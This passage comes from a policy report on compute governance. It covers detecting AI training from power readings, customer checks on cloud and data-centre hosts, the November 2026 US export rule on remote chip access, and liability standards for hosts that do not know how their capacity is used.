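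The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. It still worked when training accounted for only a fifth of the AI load, which is useful for a landlord with several tenants. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a landlord would have to install a suitable meter. It detects training by its regular rhythm, which large batches of inference and some non-AI programs may share.

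The more serious limitation is that Kimpson and colleagues did not use a real data centre. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they designed the inference pattern themselves and did not check it against real traces. Measurements of whole facilities are proprietary.

None of these studies classified the jobs of paying customers in a working commercial data centre. Rahman and Tajdari came nearest by renting chips from cloud companies, but they ran their own jobs on at most eight chips at a time. An earlier study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which measured power for planning purposes, provides some indirect evidence. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings: training came within about 3 per cent of the available power at its peaks, while inference left about 21 per cent spare. Training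 and inference therefore differ on average at commercial scale, but this does not show how often a provider would misjudge an individual customer.

In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Several have since been published, for single chips and for a simulated building. A regulator could reasonably use them to justify a trial of a classifier at a few commercial sites, where providers would compare its results with what cooperative customers say they ran. Penalising anyone based on a classifier alone would be premature.

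The results are also weaker against customers who try to mislead the host. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, disguising the training cut detection to between 43 and 87 per cent, although it usually slows the training down.

### What encryption hides

Encryption protects a customer's data on disk and in transit, but the machine must normally decrypt the data to work on it, and a cloud provider could then in principle read it from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the code and data in a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that hides them even from the provider's own software. The H100 has this feature, as do many server processors from Intel and AMD.

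Neither technique changes the number of chips a customer rents, the length of the rental, the bill or the electricity the chips draw. The provider can still see how much data moves between machines, and when. So it can still calculate the same upper bound on compute from chip-hours, and should mostly still be able to classify the work from power or traffic. The provider may lose access to some of the detailed counters inside the chip, since these can reveal something about the work. It would then have to assume a utilisation rate, and its estimate of the compute would be as wide as the range in the table.

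Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its parameters. Measuring these signals once a second carries little risk of this, but measuring them ten million times a second might expose the secrets that encryption is supposed to protect. A law that allowed such fast measurements would therefore have to limit who could keep the recordings.

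Confidential computing could also let a customer prove facts about a job that the host cannot observe. The chip can certify a chosen fact, such as which dataset the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024, but nobody had yet fully validated it in production.

### Reinforcement learning

Training was easier to distinguish from inference when nearly all of it consisted of predicting text from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is inference that generates the attempts from which the model learns. Chips doing this work run only forward passes, without the backward passes or optimiser updates that would identify it as training. A developer may assign this work to separate chips or have the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the model.

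A classifier that judges one chip at a time, or a few seconds at a time, could therefore label most of the job as inference. Suppose the 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above went to reinforcement learning, with 80 per cent used to generate attempts. The provider would record only about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which is below the EU's threshold. If the law counted the generated attempts as part of training, the total would be about four times the threshold.

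None of the four recent tests lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so their accuracy figures provide little evidence about it. Heim and colleagues treated reinforcement learning as one way to refine a finished model on a smaller dataset. That was reasonable at the time, but developers have since put a much larger share of their compute into it.

Outside traffic is a weak clue to whether a customer is training a model, because text takes up little space. A company using a model to summarise its own archive would also look much the same as one that is training.

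Chip-hours include all the work, whatever its type. So for a customer doing a lot of reinforcement learning, a regulator should start from the total compute and ask the developer how it was divided between types of work.

### Runs on more than one host

All these methods assume that a single host can observe the whole run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that detecting runs split among several providers is probably practical if providers identify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that developers could exceed existing compute thresholds by spreading a run over many small sites, although the cost rises steeply with the size of the run.

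## Checking customers, including foreign ones

Seferis and Fist's method for catching split training runs depends on each provider knowing whose run it is hosting. Every provider knows who pays it, but the payer may be a shell company, a subsidiary or a reseller.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a company called Tamarin Labs asks a cloud provider for 20,000 H100s for 60 days, enough for up to about 10²⁶ FLOP. Before giving Tamarin a login, the provider confirms that the company exists. It takes the registered name, number and address from the national company registry rather than from documents Tamarin sends. It also confirms that the person signing the contract is authorised to do so, and that the money comes from an account in Tamarin's name. If an unrelated company pays the bill, that company may be the real customer.

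The provider then traces who owns and controls Tamarin, up to named people where possible. Which owners matter depends on the test used. Egan and Heim would ask about anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. The US government's Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions from listed companies to the firms they own, sets the threshold at 50 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays that rule until 10 January 2027.

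National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the Affiliates Rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so it covers Tamarin if one listed company holds 30 per cent and another holds 20. It also covers Tamarin if a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of Tamarin, although the listed company's economic share is then only a quarter. But the test is ownership, not control, so the rule would not automatically cover Tamarin if a listed company held 49 per cent and had the right to appoint the board. Egan and Heim's questions would alert the provider to all of these cases, but many company registries don't record ultimate owners, so the provider may have to rely partly on what Tamarin tells it.

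Next the provider asks what the work is, roughly how much compute it needs, and who it is for, since Tamarin could be training a model under contract for somebody else.

Screening means comparing the names of the company, its directors and its owners with government lists of restricted parties. The US publishes a combined list, the Consolidated Screening List. Once the Affiliates Rule takes effect, that list will no longer be enough, because it does not name the subsidiaries the rule covers. The provider therefore has to finish the ownership step before it can screen properly.

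A bank might recheck a business customer every year or so. That interval is too long for compute, since Tamarin's 60-day run would be over before the first recheck. The provider should also repeat the check after a change such as a new owner, a different payer or a large increase in capacity.

Finally, the provider keeps the evidence, the answers and its decision. It should also keep its files on customers it turns away, because they will probably try another host.

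A reseller can defeat these checks without anyone lying. If Tamarin buys its 20,000 chips from a reseller, the provider carries out every step correctly but ends up with a file on the reseller instead of Tamarin. The law could require the provider to identify the reseller's customers, but resellers will resist giving their client list to a supplier that may compete with them. The law could instead require the reseller to do the checks, but this works only if a regulator can penalise the reseller. A reasonable compromise is to let the reseller check small customers and require it to name any customer above a set size to the provider.

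### Two designs from 2024

California's SB 1047 and the US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal both required customer checks, but they chose which customers to check in almost opposite ways.

| | SB 1047 | Commerce Department proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Operators of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers |
| Which customers | Anyone using enough compute to train a covered model | Every foreign customer, however small |
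| Ownership | Not listed among the required details | Beneficial owners |
| Reports | Records to the Attorney General on request | Large training runs by foreign customers, within 15 days |
| Power to stop a customer | Operator must be able to shut down the customer's resources | Department could restrict accounts from named countries or people |
| Records | Seven years | Two years after the account closes or was last used |

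SB 1047 would have required the cluster's operator to collect the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact details. The operator would also have had to log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. If the customer returned for another large job, the operator would have had to repeat the assessment.

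The bill's checks did not depend on where the customer came from. An unknown start-up in San Francisco would have faced the same questions as one in Shenzhen, which makes sense if the worry is the model. But the trigger, compute "sufficient to train a covered model", had no time limit, and even 750 H100s could train one eventually. Operators would have had to choose a sensible period themselves, and careful operators could have chosen different ones. A duty to check again before each use is also hard to apply to a customer on a continuous three-year lease.

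SB 1047 had no separate provision for resellers. A large reseller would have triggered the check, but the operator could have met the listed requirements with the reseller's own details. The shutdown requirement suited cloud providers better than colocation operators, which can only cut the power.

Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was. He did not single out the cluster duties, but they used the same definition of a covered model and so had the same weakness.

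The Commerce Department's proposal combined two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on AI training. The proposal would therefore have checked foreigners renting even one cheap server, since a hacker may need only one, but would have required AI reports only on very large models that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would have covered the customer's identity and security practices, the training run's estimated FLOP and expected dates, and the type of accelerator.

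It covered resellers much more thoroughly. American resellers counted as providers. A foreign reseller had to run its own programme for identifying customers, and the American provider had to be able to give the department a copy. If the reseller broke the rules and did not fix the violation, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days. The reseller would also have reported its customers' large training runs to the provider, which would have passed the reports on.

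This would have given the American provider a description of the reseller's procedures, but not proof that the reseller followed them. The trade associations objected mainly to the breadth of the definitions and the cost, which had more to do with the thousands of small accounts. Providers would also have had to ask every customer some questions to learn which ones were foreign.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the instruction behind the AI reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the rule on identity checks, but it does not appear to have issued a final version.

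SB 1047 had a more sensible rule for which customers to check, but the Commerce Department had better rules on ownership and resellers. A legislature could combine the two.

### Renting chips without exporting them

American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) because the provider does not send the user any of these items. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited guidance for the whole cloud industry.

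Checking customers mattered little for AI until October 2022, when the US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

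In October 2023 the Bureau required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This clearly covered a Chinese company's foreign branches, as the Bureau later confirmed in guidance summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The Bureau did not expressly state in the rule whether a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company.

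In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. In guidance issued at the same time, it warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese parties and those models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Because the warning focused on weapons and military intelligence, companies could reasonably conclude that ordinary commercial renting was still allowed.

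The Remote Access Security Act is meant to settle the question. It would give the Bureau power over access through cloud services as well as over shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate does.

Also in January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licences to ship certain advanced chips to China itself. One condition required the recipient to have rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. On the common reading of the law at the time, a data centre in China with licensed American chips therefore had to screen its remote users, while one in Malaysia could rent the same chips to most Chinese companies without screening them.

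### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released for public inspection an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on publication three days later. The National Law Review links the rule's timing to allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China. Unusually, the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

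Its main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule had let exporters send more than twice that amount to a customer each year without a licence.

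The restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. They include the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not a company that Chinese citizens founded and run from Singapore, unless its ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate.

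The restriction extends beyond the data centre's direct customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it also applies if an unrestricted customer trains or helps to train a model for a Chinese company, or provides one to it. This closes the obvious route through a reseller or contractor, but it also creates a measurement problem. If a Canadian developer uses 10,000 chips in Malaysia to serve a model to thousands of businesses, some of them Chinese, it is unclear how many of the chips count as "for" the Chinese ones.

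Because the threshold counts linked data centres together, a host can't avoid it by dividing one customer's chips between two buildings.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a Thai data centre buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and two years later offers 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the new use as a transfer within Thailand, even though the chips haven't moved, so whoever owns or operates them must get a licence first. This applies even if the chips are in foreign-made servers and, as Morrison Foerster points out, even if the current owner had no part in the original import.

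The rule makes the chip seller responsible for much of the record keeping. The seller must obtain, and be able to show the Bureau, details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. The National Law Review adds that a seller exporting without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need permission.

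The American government relies on chip sellers to enforce these checks and does not inspect the Thai data centre's customer files itself. This depends on the data centre needing more chips, and on the seller refusing to supply them until it has seen evidence of the checks. The seller will usually see a description of the procedures and a list of results, so a data centre that omitted one customer might well go undetected. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to the information they now need from their customers.

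Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant", although the 12,000,000 TPP threshold is the obvious guess.

Restricted companies may use the chips without a licence for one type of work, commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement to the Bureau. These systems choose which products or videos to show a user. They must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose and must not generate new content. A host will find this hard to confirm, because the same H100s can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, and the classifiers in the previous section were not designed to distinguish a recommender from other AI models.

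A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, which does not appear in the Bureau's summary. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries, but their suppliers must report the recipient, location, model, quantity and TPP of the chips every month. Those reports could be very useful to a compute regulator. They resemble the chip sales reports that Chaudhry proposed in 2024, but cover only five countries and mostly American companies.

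The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and the National Law Review concludes that it does not reach compute rented from an American facility. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, although sanctions and the restrictions on military uses would still apply. The January 2024 proposal would have required checks on such a customer.

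### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau presents the new rule as an extension of existing controls on chips, and conditions on how a buyer may use a chip are fairly ordinary in export law. According to WilmerHale, however, the Bureau appears to be claiming authority over the service of providing computing power when the provider is a foreign company and nothing crosses a border.

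WilmerHale's best evidence is that the Bureau had advised for years that such services were outside its rules, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agency can support a bill to remove doubt about its existing power without conceding that it lacks that power. However, the Bureau's record would be uncomfortable for the government to explain in court.

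The Bureau's legal case is probably strongest for new shipments, since it can refuse a licence if it dislikes the intended use. Its case looks weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns and still operates in the same building. The 90-day provision is the most doubtful. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, and the stated consequence of not having a licence is "future export restrictions". That threat may be enough to make a data centre comply if it wants Nvidia's next chips, whatever a court would decide.

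The Bureau also claimed in its preamble that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China had always applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's compute. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review openly mocks the retroactive reading. The May 2025 guidance gives companies a good argument that they had no fair warning.

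The two controls now overlap in a slightly confusing way. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to one Chinese company, the rental is below the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but the older control applies because the customer has 60 per cent of the compute. If a data centre with 20,000 H100s rents 2,000 to the same company, the customer has only 10 per cent, but the rental exceeds the new threshold.

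A court may not resolve any of this soon, because the 2018 Act exempts export rules from most of the usual judicial review of agency decisions. Courts are more likely to consider the question when the Bureau tries to penalise someone. If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, much of the argument about future conduct would disappear.

### Host countries and Nvidia

The rule depends on companies outside the US. It warns that if a government tolerates evasion, the US may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to find out how their data centres are being used.

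The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the chips most commonly used as accelerators. These disclosures are close to the main fields of the capacity return proposed earlier and would allow the same check of chips against electricity, but they would not show who rents the chips. American exporters must collect information about the data centre's customers. The Malaysian and American governments would therefore each hold half of the information they need, and would have to share it to find a Chinese company that used a large cluster under another name.

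Malaysia has its own reasons to be wary of a system in which its data centres pass customer information to an American supplier for possible inspection in Washington. The data centres may have promised their customers confidentiality, and the system bypasses Malaysian regulators. A national register with its own customer checks would let Malaysia answer American questions through its own officials.

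Nvidia has reportedly also set its own limit on sales to buyers that rent mostly to Chinese firms. A dominant supplier can set a limit faster than a government can write a rule, and buyers have few alternatives. But it can also relax the limit when it wants more sales, and a very large data centre could still rent thousands of chips to Chinese firms without renting "mostly" to them.

### What these checks can do for AI safety

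The Bureau justifies the rule partly by citing dangers that AI safety researchers also worry about, including more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the rule selects customers by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. If a Chinese hospital group rents 800 H100s in Malaysia to train a model that reads scans, the host needs a licence, but the customer's headquarters would not trigger that requirement if an unknown Canadian start-up rented 50,000, enough for a frontier run. The recommender exception is the only general exemption based on what the customer does with the chips, and it gives the government no information about how capable or safe the remaining models are.

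The rule can make it harder and more expensive for Chinese developers to train very large models. This could make AI safer, because if fewer developers can reach the frontier, governments may have more time to agree on precautions and fewer companies can make a catastrophic mistake. But a Chinese developer that rents computing power in Malaysia leaves billing and usage records with a host that other governments can question. If it moves to Chinese chips at home, those governments lose access to such records.

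The rule's most useful contribution to safety may be an unintended one, the customer records it requires. To comply, foreign data centres must find out who owns their customers and how much computing power each one has, and they must be able to show evidence of their checks. A safety regulator would want almost the same records, but it would need to check every customer above a certain size, with the customer's country as one item in the screening rather than the reason for it. The threshold could be much higher than 12,000,000 TPP, because a safety regulator has no need to keep small clusters from anyone. At 100,000,000 TPP, the figure suggested earlier for registration, a customer would need about 6,300 H100s before the host had to check it.

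## Treating hosts that do not know how their capacity is used

A cloud provider can verify Tamarin Labs' directors, owners and bank account and still not know what the company is doing with 20,000 accelerators. If Tamarin trains a very large model without telling the regulator, the provider's legal fault, if any, depends largely on why it did not know.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Some hosts cannot see what their customers are doing. A landlord knows the terms of the lease and how much power the tenant uses, but it cannot log in to the tenant's machines. Fining the landlord for a training run that the tenant did not report would not change this. The landlord would either demand access to the machines, which the tenant has good reasons to refuse, or stop leasing to AI companies. The law should require such a host to report only what it knows, and regulators should get the rest from someone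 else.

Other hosts could find out how their capacity is used but have not asked. A provider that rents out whole machines could send its customer a short question about the work, but it doesn't, because it earns the same rent whatever the answer is. The provider has no bad intent, and the law can easily fix the problem by requiring it to ask.

A few hosts choose not to ask how customers use their capacity because they suspect they would not like the answer. A sales director might tell staff never to discuss training plans with customers, or a provider might start deleting its usage records after a week. A duty to ask does less good with these hosts because they will ask vaguely and accept any reply, so the law has to treat them as though they had known.

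A host's records don't show whether it never thought to ask customers how they use its capacity or deliberately avoided asking. To tell the difference, a regulator needs evidence such as an internal email or a former employee's testimony. A duty to ask removes most of this difficulty, because a host with no answer on file is then in breach whatever its motive. The regulator has to prove deliberate avoidance only against hosts that asked and then ignored the answers.

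A host can also sell confidential computing, which hides customers' work even from the host. Customers usually want it to protect trade secrets, so regulators should not treat encryption as a sign of guilt. But a host could also cite trade secrets as a reason to stop recording how many accelerators each customer had. The statute should therefore list a few records that every host must keep, such as who paid, for how many accelerators and on which dates, and should not require hosts to know more.

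### What each standard makes a host do

A standard based on knowledge has to specify what a host must know to be penalised. Training a large model is legal, so a host can be certain that it is hosting a large run without knowing whether anything is wrong. The penalty should depend on whether the host knew that the customer had failed to report the run or had lied about it.

The simplest standard is a **strict duty by capacity**. A host must register if its site has 10 megawatts of IT power, whatever it knows about the work done there. The November 2026 US export rule's licence requirement for chips sent to five named countries works the same way.

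When the registration threshold is set in megawatts, a sensible host measures its capacity and files the form, or perhaps builds a slightly smaller site to stay under the threshold. It has no reason to avoid learning about its customers, because its duty is the same whether or not it knows what they do. But the regulator learns nothing about training runs from the filing.

A strict duty to register is different from strict liability for what customers do. A host that had to pay whenever a customer failed to report a run would be insuring customers it could not observe. It would prefer well-known developers and charge unknown ones more or turn them away, even though most of the unknown ones would just be new and only some might be dangerous.

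Under an **actual knowledge** standard, a host is responsible only once it knows how its capacity is being used. The best-known example is the exemption for hosting services in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which covers businesses that store material for their users. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, note that the Act preserves key legal structures from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that, under that directive, a host was not liable for stored material if it had no actual knowledge of illegal content or activity, or if it acted quickly to remove the material once it knew. Article 8 of the Act also rules out any general duty to monitor users or look for illegal activity.

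The exemption covers stored information, so it can only serve as a model for a law on training runs. It works tolerably for websites because outsiders can see an illegal post and notify the host. A training run isn't visible to them, so the host may never receive the notice that would give it actual knowledge.

The standard also gives a host a reason to learn as little as possible. Suppose a provider rents out 20,000 accelerators for six months at $2 an hour each, for a total of about $175 million. If the provider looks into the work and finds an unreported run, it must act and may lose the rest of the money. It can keep the money without breaking any rule by not looking. Its lawyers would presumably recommend short-lived logs, no questions from the sales team, and a clause making the customer solely responsible for compliance.

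Article 7 of the Act reduces this problem slightly. A host does not lose its exemption just for investigating voluntarily, but anything it discovers still counts as knowledge. The European Court of Justice also considers whether a host played a "neutral" or an "active" role, according to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*. If a compute law copied that test, a cloud provider whose engineers helped a customer tune its training job might lose its protection. A cautious provider would then stop helping, and would know even less about how its capacity is used.

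If a host does not know how its capacity is used, a regulator can write to tell it. The November rule lets the US government notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular items or customers, as WilmerHale explains. This power is useful, but only for customers the government already suspects.

**Reason to know.** The US export regulations define knowledge more broadly. The definition, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The regulator can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a university law blog, traces the test to American anti-bribery law, which has used it since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents. The export regulations adopted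 it in 1996. The test suits compute quite well because a reseller can stand between a host and the real user, much as an agent stands between a company and an official.

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), part of the May 2025 guidance, applied the knowledge test to AI training. It covered chips that a foreign data centre already had and did not let companies "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. The statement also warned that the US might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the companies had broken no rule. A foreign host that wants more American chips therefore has a commercial reason to ask how customers use its capacity, whatever the knowledge test requires.

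The definition lists "reason to know" as another term for knowledge, but it still requires a company to be aware of something, so a careless host that never considered what its customer was doing might fall outside it. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed treating a company as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not, which would have covered such a host. BIS thought this would change little in practice. The definition still had the older wording in August 2026, so the proposal evidently never took effect in that form.

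BIS has also made it harder for companies to claim ignorance by publishing what it knows. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes 2025 guidance that "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry" about Chinese chips that were probably made in violation of US rules. A compute regulator could similarly publish the names of companies that had used false identities to rent accelerators.

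Under a reason-to-know standard, a sensible host trains its staff to pass on suspicions and takes legal advice on difficult cases. It does not have to ask anything if nothing seems odd. Hosts cannot be sure what counts as "a high probability", so a cautious host will turn away customers whom a bolder one accepts.

Under a duty to ask and keep the answer, the host must obtain a signed statement, known as a certificate, from the customer. *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (2024) summarises a similar recommendation that banks, in some circumstances, ask customers to certify that they comply with the export regulations. A sensible host adds the form to its contract, refuses access until the customer returns it, and files it. Even if the host never reads the form, a named person at the customer has made a specific claim.

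In its guidance for exporters, BIS lets a company take the customer's word unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the company must inquire and then reconsider everything it knows. If it is still worried, it should either drop the transaction or give BIS the facts and wait. It must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for, and an employee's knowledge can count as the company's own.

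BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and a customer who declines routine installation and training. Equivalents for compute could include a company with three employees and no product that rents 10,000 accelerators, a customer who says it will run a chatbot but orders the expensive network that training needs, and an order split into two halves, each just too small to require a certificate.

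In January 2026 the list also had a red flag specifically for cloud providers, which covered helping to train powerful models for customers based outside certain favoured countries. The red flag relied on an export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Holland & Knight report that the November rule removed that control, so the red flag no longer has anything to refer to.

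A sensible host writes its own list of red flags, shares it with its sales and support teams, and records how it resolved each case. But a landlord that hears nothing from its tenant has very few red flags to investigate, so this standard works much better alongside a duty to ask.

### Four hosts under five standards

To compare the standards, consider these hypothetical hosts, assuming every accelerator is an H100. A landlord leases one tenant a hall with 60 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 43,000 accelerators. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. A bare-metal provider rents 20,000 accelerators to one customer for six months. A cloud has 30,000 accelerators spread over 5,000 accounts, most of them tiny. One account belongs to a reseller, which rents 8,000 of the cloud's accelerators and sublets 7,000 to a single developer and the rest to small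 customers.

| Standard | Landlord | Bare-metal provider | Cloud | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict duty by capacity | Registers the hall | Registers the site | Registers its sites | Escapes, unless rented capacity counts |
| Actual knowledge | Owes nothing unless told | Owes nothing unless told | Unclear if only its software noticed the run | Owes nothing unless told |
| Reason to know | Depends on what it must know | Probably knows of training, but not the FLOP | Liable for a few large accounts at most | Liable if it avoids asking the developer |
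| Duty to ask | One certificate | One certificate | A few, including one from the reseller | One, from the developer |
| Duty to investigate red flags | Few flags: meter, deliveries, news | Order, network, support requests | The same, plus usage records | Orders, payments, support requests |

Under a reason-to-know standard, the landlord's liability depends on what the statute requires it to have reason to know. It can hardly deny that a tenant with 43,000 accelerators might be carrying out a large training run, particularly if the tenant has told the newspapers. If the law penalised hosts with reason to know of a large run, news reports could be enough to make the landlord liable. The law should instead penalise only hosts with reason to know of an unreported run. The landlord would then almost always be safe, because it does not know what the tenant has told the regulator.

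The bare-metal provider can guess that a customer who wants 20,000 accelerators on one fast network is probably training a model, but not whether the run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach that at 40 per cent utilisation, the customer would need 146 days of uninterrupted training, which is 80 per cent of the rental. If the customer spends half the rental on small experiments or on answering users' requests, it stays below the threshold. The provider is therefore not aware of a high probability of such a run, and an honest provider would have to ask the customer.

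An actual-knowledge standard is hard to apply to a cloud that uses software to classify its customers' work. The software may label a job as a large training run without any employee reading the alert. The export guidance attributes an employee's knowledge to the company, but it was not written with unread alerts in mind. The cloud has a reason to leave alerts unread if unread ones never count as knowledge, and a reason to switch the software off if they always do. A statute could avoid both problems by requiring a person to review alerts about the largest accounts within a few days, and treating the company as informed after that deadline.

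The same cloud shows why an alert should lead to an inquiry rather than a finding of knowledge. If software wrongly flagged 3 per cent of accounts, roughly the error rate in the best recent test on individual jobs, it would flag about 150 of the 5,000 by mistake. If five customers were training large models and the software caught them all, only about 3 per cent of the flagged accounts would be correct, so an alert alone would not establish a high probability that a customer was training one. Checking only accounts big enough for a large run would remove nearly all of the false alarms, and the cloud could reasonably be required to ask the customers still flagged what they are doing.

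If the register covers only sites, a strict duty does not apply to the reseller, which has no building and owns no machines. The law can close this gap by also counting the capacity a business has contracted to resell. The reseller would then have to register, because its 8,000 H100s come to about 127,000,000 TPP, above the registration threshold of 100,000,000 suggested earlier.

The reseller also makes the cloud's duty to ask less useful, because it can truthfully answer that the 8,000 accelerators are for resale. BIS's red flags cover a similar case, in which a distributor orders chipmaking equipment that it could never use itself, and the seller has to resolve the uncertainty about the real user before going ahead. The reseller should therefore give the cloud a copy of each large customer's certificate, as well as naming those customers as suggested earlier.

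### Combining the standards

None of the five standards suits all four hosts. A legislature can combine them by giving each business the duties it can actually perform.

Whether a host must register should depend only on its capacity. A landlord that knows nothing about its tenant's work can still register the data hall, and no host can avoid registering by claiming ignorance. Registering should not make a host responsible for what its customers do.

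Above a set size, the host should also have to obtain a certificate of use before it gives a customer access. The threshold for customer checks suggested earlier, 100,000,000 TPP or about 6,300 H100s, would work here too. A landlord that doesn't know which chips its tenant has installed could use 10 megawatts of IT power instead. The certificate needs only a few specific statements:

1. who will use the capacity, if it is not the company signing;
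2. how many accelerators the customer is using for the same work at other hosts;
3. whether it plans any training run above the reporting threshold, and if so, the regulator's reference number for its notice;
4. that it will correct the certificate within five working days if any of this changes.

The reference number lets the host check that a notice exists without seeing its contents. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, suggested a similar division of work between countries. Developers would report to their own governments, and cloud companies would confirm that the developers had done so. A customer that signs its contract a year in advance won't have a number yet, so it should be able to supply one any time before the run starts.

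The duty to report the run itself should fall on whoever controls the chips, meaning whoever decides which job runs. This is normally the developer. The bare-metal provider owns its 20,000 accelerators and can switch them off, but its customer decides what they compute, so the customer should report the run. A cloud that trains a model to order, using the customer's data and its own engineers, would have to report the run. If a company trains a model under contract for somebody else, the company that launches the job should report it and name its client.

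A host that relies on a certificate in good faith should be protected from penalties if the customer lied. BIS's 2004 proposal is a useful model for the conditions. To qualify for protection, an exporter would have had to screen the parties against government lists, look for and resolve red flags, and report any it found to BIS before shipping. It would have lost the protection if it actually knew, or was aware, that the facts were probably otherwise, even if BIS had agreed that the red flags were resolved.

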